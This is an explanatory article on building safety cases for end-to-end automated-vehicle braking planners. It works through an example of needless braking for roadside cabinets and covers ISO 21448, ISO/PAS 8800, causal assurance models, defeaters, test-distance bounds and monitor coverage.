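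The two accident models leave out needless braking. In the example of Vaicenavicius and colleagues, a false alarm is only a nuisance, and in the model of Popov and colleagues, an accident can begin only with a real hazard on the road. Vaicenavicius and colleagues explain that false alarms can be added if the trigger is known, by estimating how often it occurs and how often the car brakes for it. If there is one cabinet per 10 km of open road, 3,000 varied passes without needless braking would bound the rate at about one event per 10,000 km. At ten seconds each, those passes would take a little over eight hours, whereas meeting as many cabinets in ordinary driving would take 30,000 km. For an end-to-end planner with unknown triggers, testers don't know what to drive past. Vaicenavicius and colleagues concede that brute-force testing may then be the only way to prepare for a rare combination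 of conditions.

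## How a safety case argues about unknown triggers

Scene edits test only the objects that somebody thought to edit, and failure-free driving only puts an upper bound on how often triggers occur. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, international regulation requires such an argument for the approval of automated vehicles, and the manufacturer's reasoning will be scrutinized again in any liability case.

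Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. They split a broad claim at the top into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. Suppose the company whose planner braked for signal cabinets has retrained it on more varied recordings. The planner is end-to-end and has memory, and the company wants to argue that the planner's braking is safe enough for city streets.

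### A claim that tests can support

Clause 11 of ISO 21448, as Abrecht and colleagues summarise it, requires developers to validate that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. "Acceptable" is too vague to test, so developers need an acceptance criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for choosing one, for example that the automated function should be at least as safe as what it replaces, or that its benefits should outweigh any new risks. Developers then derive validation targets, which are measurable goals for particular tests. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a limit of one undesired event per million kilometres.

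The company adopts that limit for needless hard braking and sets a separate one for failures to brake. It needs both, because a planner that never braked would meet the first.

Direct testing can show that the system meets the target for needless braking. By the rule of three, 3 million km without an event would support the target with 95% confidence, and 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would cover that distance in a month. This works only if the cars run the same software throughout and every needless braking event can be identified from the logs.

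### Burton's causal model

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, takes ISO 21448's causal chain, which runs from trigger to harm, and extends it back into the training process. A cause, such as biased training data, leaves the model with an insufficiency. Certain inputs turn the insufficiency into an error, and the system fails if later processing does not correct the error. Engineers can intervene and take measurements at each of these steps, which gives four categories of evidence.

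| Category | Example for the braking planner |
|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | A month of test driving without needless hard braking |
| Evaluation of the model's insufficiencies | Tests that add and remove roadside objects |
| Measures during operation | The share of wrong braking commands that a separate check stops |
| Measures during design | Training recordings of cabinets on open roads |

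For direct measurement, let $A(i)$ mean that input $i$ meets the stated assumptions, for example that the street lies within the ODD. Let $G(i)$ mean that the planner's output for that input meets its safety guarantee. The measured failure rate is

$$\lambda = \frac{\#\{i : A(i) \text{ and not } G(i)\}}{\#\{i : A(i)\}},$$

and the system passes if $1-\lambda$ exceeds the acceptance criterion. Burton concedes that the result depends on the mix of inputs in the test, and that nobody can fully describe how often each input occurs on real roads. Getting from the test results to the true failure rate therefore takes what Burton calls a "leap of faith". The other categories of evidence are there to make the leap smaller.

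The calculation also includes measures that act during operation. If the planner commands needless hard braking once per 20,000 km and a check stops 98% of these commands (its diagnostic coverage), one per million km remains.

In an example about pedestrian detection, Burton traces some false detections to spurious correlations in the training data. One countermeasure is work on the training set, judged by how well the model keeps different concepts apart. The other is checks during operation, judged by their coverage. Burton adds that a safety case must show that such a measured property is connected to real failures. This is hard to show, because a network could separate "cabinet" from "junction" perfectly in its internal features and still brake for both.

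### The argument tree

The company's tree has one top claim and five claims beneath it.

- In its ODD, the planner brakes hard without need less than once per million km, and its failures to brake stay below their own limit.
  - It brakes adequately in the known hazardous scenarios.
  - Its output depends only on relevant features of the scene.
  - Past inputs and actions affect its output only in intended ways.
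  - Other parts of the vehicle limit the harm from any trigger that remains.
  - The company will notice if any of these claims stops being true.

The strongest objection to this split is that it separates the scene from the history, when a trigger can require both. A cabinet might cause braking only if the car slowed for a cyclist a few seconds earlier. If the company tests cabinets only after steady driving, and tests different histories only on streets without cabinets, the planner passes both sets of tests. Some tests therefore have to vary the scene and the history together. Since nobody can test every combination, the safety case has to rely on its claims about harm and monitoring for the rest.

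Known hazardous scenarios are the easiest part of a safety case to support, because the company can stage each one in a simulator and on a track. This part is still weak if the catalogue of scenarios describes them too coarsely. For example, Waymo knew about construction zones, but its taxis still drove into one between the cones.

### Only relevant features

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* that a network should use the properties of the input that are relevant to its task "without becoming distracted by irrelevant features", which is the requirement behind the second claim. Some irrelevant features come from the equipment, as when a network comes to depend on the lens or image filter of the cameras that recorded its training data and the finished car uses a different one.

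They identify six points at which a safety case for a learned function needs extra justification: the assumptions about the surroundings, the performance requirements, the training process, the training data, the test data and the evidence from the tests. For the last, developers have to show that the test results hold across the whole range of inputs, even where the causes of failure are unknown.

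Burton and colleagues also tried out one kind of evidence. They trained a pedestrian detector on street scenes and looked for internal features that responded to the lower half of the body. In 383 images from Munich, the ten features they report were active for 80% to 85% of pedestrians. When they masked the lower half, this fell to between 5% and 25%. Counting missed and false detections would not have revealed what the network had learned to respond to. But legs are a sensible cue for detecting pedestrians, not a spurious one. The experiment also measured internal activity and not whether the detector still found the pedestrian, so it is weaker evidence of dependence than a changed output would be.

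For the braking planner, interventions provide better evidence. The company can add and remove objects in recorded scenes, run an audit such as CADET, and repeat the most suspicious cases in closed loop. It should also weaken the claim, because any large network responds slightly to almost everything in the image. A more defensible claim is that adding or removing an irrelevant roadside object changes the planned deceleration by less than 0.5 m/s².

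If the planner passes 3,000 randomly chosen edits of this kind, the company can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such edits would make it break the limit. The strongest objection is that this bound applies only to edits drawn from the same list of objects. If the list has benches, bins and hydrants but no cabinets, the result doesn't cover cabinets, however many edits the company runs.

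ISO/PAS 8800 comes close to addressing this problem. Hawkins (2025) explains in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* that verification must provide evidence that the system meets its safety requirements and evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". Braking for cabinets is an unintended property. The standard also requires developers to report known insufficiencies, and the inputs they affect, to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. ISO's 2024 draft of the standard, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, lists "verifying feature selection" as a possible measure in an informative annex, which developers need not follow.

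Hawkins's example of a detector for stop signs on British roads shows how easily an orderly argument can leave out irrelevant features. The detector must reach a set precision across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. These conditions all make a sign harder to see, but the list includes no irrelevant features, such as the type of post or the building behind the sign.

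The training images in the example come from Germany. The developers remove signs that Britain does not use and check that the cameras are comparable, but German posts and kerbs remain in the background. As a useful precaution, people outside the development team assemble the verification images, but the images they add also vary weather, light and obscuration. A detector that relied partly on German posts could pass at every stage if the verification images also came from German roads.

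The same example limits false stop-sign detections to what appears to be 1% of frames. At ten frames a second, that allows 360 frames with false detections an hour. The car's decision component waits for several frames before it acts, so isolated errors do little harm, but an irrelevant object may cause false detections for as long as it is in view. The requirement should therefore also limit consecutive errors.

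### The fourteen safety concerns

A company looking for weaknesses in its argument can start from the list of fourteen safety concerns, or sources of functional insufficiencies, that Abrecht and colleagues compiled at Bosch. They expanded an earlier list of nine after discussions with safety experts and sorted the concerns into four groups: the open world, the data, the characteristics of neural networks, and analysis and evaluation.

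Data bias is the concern most relevant to the cabinets. Some biases reflect the real world, where cabinets do stand at junctions, and developers add others by choosing where to record. Deliberately correcting a bias can also have side effects. If the company adds many recordings of cabinets on empty roads, the planner might learn that a cabinet means a clear road, which could be worse than the original fault. Abrecht and colleagues warn that tests may not reveal such effects.

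Brittleness means that the output can change a lot when a scene changes in a way that doesn't affect its meaning. In one example, a network identifies a monkey as a person after somebody pastes a guitar over the picture. The network had presumably seen guitars mostly with people, so this looks like a spurious correlation as well. Brittleness also includes detections that flicker from one frame to the next although the scene has barely changed.

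In a safety case, an engineer normally identifies the source of an error and argues that a measure prevents it. If nobody can trace how the network reached its output, the safety case has to rely mostly on statistical testing of a black box, which is limited in what it can prove.

The list has a large gap as a checklist for the braking planner, because it leaves out networks with memory and tasks with feedback. A company could answer all fourteen concerns without addressing a planner that keeps braking because it was braking before.

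### Only intended uses of the past

The claim about past inputs needs a specification of what the planner should remember. The company might require the planner to keep allowing for a pedestrian for at least three seconds after the pedestrian disappears behind a van. It might also require that earlier slowing for a cyclist stops affecting the plan within one second after the cyclist leaves the road.

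The evidence would be pairs of simulated drives that reach the same scene after different histories. The planned braking should differ only where the specification requires it to. None of the memory experiments described earlier used such pairs, so the company would have to produce this evidence itself.

Burton's formula still applies if each input $i$ is a whole history instead of a single image. But using histories also raises the strongest objection, which is that a planner can arrive at one street corner with billions of different histories, and a few thousand pairs are a tiny and probably unrepresentative share of them.

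The planner's design can make the claim much easier to defend. If the planner keeps only the raw images from the last two seconds, images from ten seconds ago can influence it only through the car's speed and position. An engineer can confirm this by reading the code, whereas no number of test drives could confirm it for a planner whose memory persists. However, the planner then loses all information about a pedestrian who has been hidden for more than two seconds, which breaks the three-second requirement. It could also still fail to set off after a stop, because the car's braking still affects the speed it receives as input.

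### Checks that limit the harm

The company cannot argue individually about the triggers that its tests missed, but it can argue that other parts of the vehicle limit the effects of a wrong plan. Burton lists measures including monitors that recognise unfamiliar inputs, plausibility checks on the output, a second calculation from different sensors, and restrictions outside the learned function, such as a lower speed in bad weather.

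Braking is an awkward case for these measures because it is the usual safe response to a doubtful situation. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use an automatic emergency brake as their running example and note that a wrongly executed emergency manoeuvre can cause severe harm. They call the brake safe if it always takes the car from one known safe state to another, written $EB(S) \subseteq S$, where $S$ is the set of known safe states. This definition can exclude needless braking only if the description of a state includes the traffic behind. Otherwise, a car with a van one second behind it counts as safe until the collision.

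A simple check could limit the planner's braking to 2 m/s², about the deceleration of an ordinary stop at a traffic light, unless lidar confirms an obstacle ahead. In the first example, the car braked at 5 m/s² for a cabinet, and a van one second behind hit it. With the limit, the gap between them never falls below about 10 metres.

But if the lidar misses a real pedestrian, the check increases the car's stopping distance from 50 km/h from 19 metres to 48. The check reduces unnecessary braking but makes the car more likely to stop too late, so the top claim needs a limit on each failure. Burton observes that false detections are often easier to filter out than missed ones. That helps if the system has a separate detector, but an end-to-end planner may have no detection to filter, so the check has to be applied to the braking command itself.

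The strongest objection to relying on checks is that the planner and the check may fail together. If each fails in 1 of every 1,000 dangerous situations and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 of every million. If a tenth of the planner's failures have a cause that also disables the check, both fail in about 1 of every 10,000, a hundred times as often. Heavy fog could be such a cause, and so could shared training data, since a check trained on the same recordings might also treat a cabinet as a good reason to brake. A check that uses another sensor and handwritten rules avoids the shared data, but fog could still disable both the planner and the check.

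### When training weakens the monitor

A handwritten check can become less effective when the planner changes, even if the check itself stays the same. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) demonstrated this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They trained an end-to-end driving network in CARLA and saved five versions at successive stages of training. A separate monitor used lidar and conventional software to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking.

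Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. The researchers then replayed each drive that ended in a crash and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds. The monitor's coverage is the share of those crashes it prevented. The table compares the two versions that crashed least without the monitor.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
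|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Earlier | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Later | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Earlier | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Later | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles, the later network alone crashed 26% less often than the earlier one, but the complete car crashed 18% more often. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent.

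A developer who measured coverage on the earlier network and reused the figure for the later one would have badly underestimated the later network's crash rate. Averaged over all traffic conditions, the earlier coverage predicts 0.107 crashes per km for the later network, but the actual rate was 0.174.

The simulated car was far too dangerous for road use, and the five versions came from a single course of training. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the effect can occur and do not estimate how common it is. They also designed the test so that the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one, which leaves out needless braking. In real traffic, a network that learned bolder manoeuvres might also cause the monitor to brake more often.

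The 98% coverage in the company's safety case applies only to the version of the planner it was measured on. After retraining, the company has to measure the planner and the check together again. It can't validly multiply the new failure rate by the old coverage figure.

### Writing down the doubts

A company that has spent years on a planner has a strong incentive to collect evidence in its favour. Loba and colleagues describe how engineers commonly finish the system first and write the argument at the end. They then tend to base the argument on whatever evidence exists, a bias that has contributed to severe incidents in aviation and elsewhere.

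UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, encourages the opposite order. Loba and colleagues cite an interpretation that the standard bases product development on the safety case. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) write in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that it also identifies difficulties specific to neural networks, such as vulnerability to manipulated inputs, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. If the company had written the claim about relevant features before collecting data, it would have known that it needed recordings of roadside objects away from their usual places.

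Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, gives counter-arguments a formal place in the tree. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that developers should search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim may be false. They must answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual risk. The goal is a judgement that the system is safe, which no credible new information would overturn.

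The framework also limits engineers to five ways of supporting a claim: making a vague claim concrete, replacing it with an equivalent one, dividing it into parts, calculating it from other quantities or supporting it with evidence. The company made "acceptably safe" concrete when it chose a limit per million km, and it used a calculation when it multiplied the planner's error rate by the share of errors that the check misses. A side claim can justify each step. For the multiplication, the side claim is that the coverage figure comes from the current version of the planner. The results of Terrosi and colleagues are a defeater for any case that omits this side claim.

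One defeater for the claim about relevant features could be that the planner brakes for a kind of roadside object missing from the editing tests. The company can respond by choosing test objects at random from street photographs taken in a new city, instead of from a list its engineers wrote. This reduces the doubt but does not remove it. The safety case must state the remaining doubt as an accepted risk, where a regulator can read it, whereas a conventional argument could omit it.

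Writing down doubts helps only with the doubts somebody has thought of. Chen and colleagues offer a template meant to make the search for doubts systematic. It divides a vehicle's development and use into 15 stages, such as test planning and incident handling, and has users examine each under six headings (people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment), which gives 90 places to look for a gap. Using it should reveal an untrained labelling team or a missing test report. It is much less likely to lead anyone to consider a grey cabinet as a trigger, because it covers the work of developing a planner, not what is in the street.

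### After release and after each update

Some unknown triggers will appear only once the vehicles are in use. Abrecht and colleagues write that clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in the field, to check the earlier risk estimate and to find new risks as the surroundings change. For learned systems, Abbaspour and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 also requires manufacturers to have a way to respond to unacceptable risks and to re-approve any modified AI system before it returns to the road. The ISO draft also has a section on periodically re-evaluating the whole safety argument, even if nobody has changed the software.

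Monitoring of the braking planner has to record more than collisions to be useful. The company could save every case in which the planner commanded hard braking and the lidar check found nothing ahead. These cases would include many needless braking commands that the check made harmless, so the company could learn about a trigger before it hurts anyone.

The strongest objection to the monitoring claim is that a dependence can go unnoticed as long as the planner behaves correctly. If a planner brakes at junctions because it sees a cabinet, it produces no disagreement or complaint when stopping is correct anyway. To find the dependence, the company could take a random sample of ordinary stops from the field, remove objects from the recorded images and run the planner again. This checks for the dependence itself as well as its consequences, but it will still miss the dependence on cabinets if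 nobody thinks to remove them.

An update invalidates the test results but not the test scenes or the list of doubts. The company can rerun thousands of edited scenes overnight. Repeating the 3 million km of driving would take its 100 test cars another month, so with monthly updates the cars would do nothing else. A fleet of 3,000 cars would cover the distance in about a day, but the update would already be on the road by then.

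One compromise is to give each update to the 100 cars first and to the rest a month later. Waymo's problem with school buses supports such a delay, since the company didn't notice it until weeks after releasing the update widely.

### Whether an end-to-end planner can have such a case

Some researchers think that an end-to-end planner can have a convincing safety case. Chen and colleagues apply their template to the development of an end-to-end vehicle, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) proposes reusable arguments, based on the planner SimLingo, for planners that combine vision, language and action. One good reason for this optimism is that the most direct evidence of whether a planner relies on irrelevant features comes from changing the input and watching the plan, which works just as well without separate modules in between.

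A safety-case pattern shows where evidence should go but doesn't supply it. For SimLingo, the available evidence includes that it ran red lights in clear daylight and that its performance dropped when researchers removed the warning sign from a construction site. A safety case that reported this evidence honestly would have to list both findings as defeaters, meaning reasons to doubt its claims.

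Others doubt that developers can make such a safety case without narrowing the function's use or adding separate checks. Rueß and Burton argue that traditional safety engineering relies on predictable behaviour, a well-defined setting, a complete specification and a responsible human as a fallback, and that AI systems no longer meet these conditions. Burton expects that a convincing argument may be impossible for many learned functions unless developers restrict the functions' operating conditions or accept that they will be available less often. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that the public evidence for end-to-end planners still consists mainly of benchmark results, with few formal guarantees.

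The two positions are closer than they sound, because the survey also expects practical end-to-end systems to need mechanisms that monitor or constrain the planner, and notes that developers can add these without giving up end-to-end learning. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) provides a small example, in which a fixed end-to-end planner was given facts about the scene from a vision-language model. Feeding the facts into two learned components changed the planner's choices but did not improve its driving. The paper favours a separate fact check, because engineers can then see exactly how the added reasoning affected the decision and use this in a safety argument.

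It is still disputed whether the planner's own evidence could ever be strong enough without a check that has its own sensor. That evidence is currently too weak to support the claim about relevant features, because nobody can list everything a camera might record in a city. For the claim about needless braking, such a check and a month of driving with each version could provide most of the evidence.

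Restricting a vehicle's use helps only if it limits the objects the vehicle can encounter. Excluding snow and night driving still leaves every roadside cabinet as a possible trigger. Restricting the vehicle to a fixed 10 km bus route helps more, because engineers can photograph every permanent object along it and test the planner with each one removed. Parked vans, skips and market stalls will still come and go, but the list of possible triggers becomes short enough to work through.
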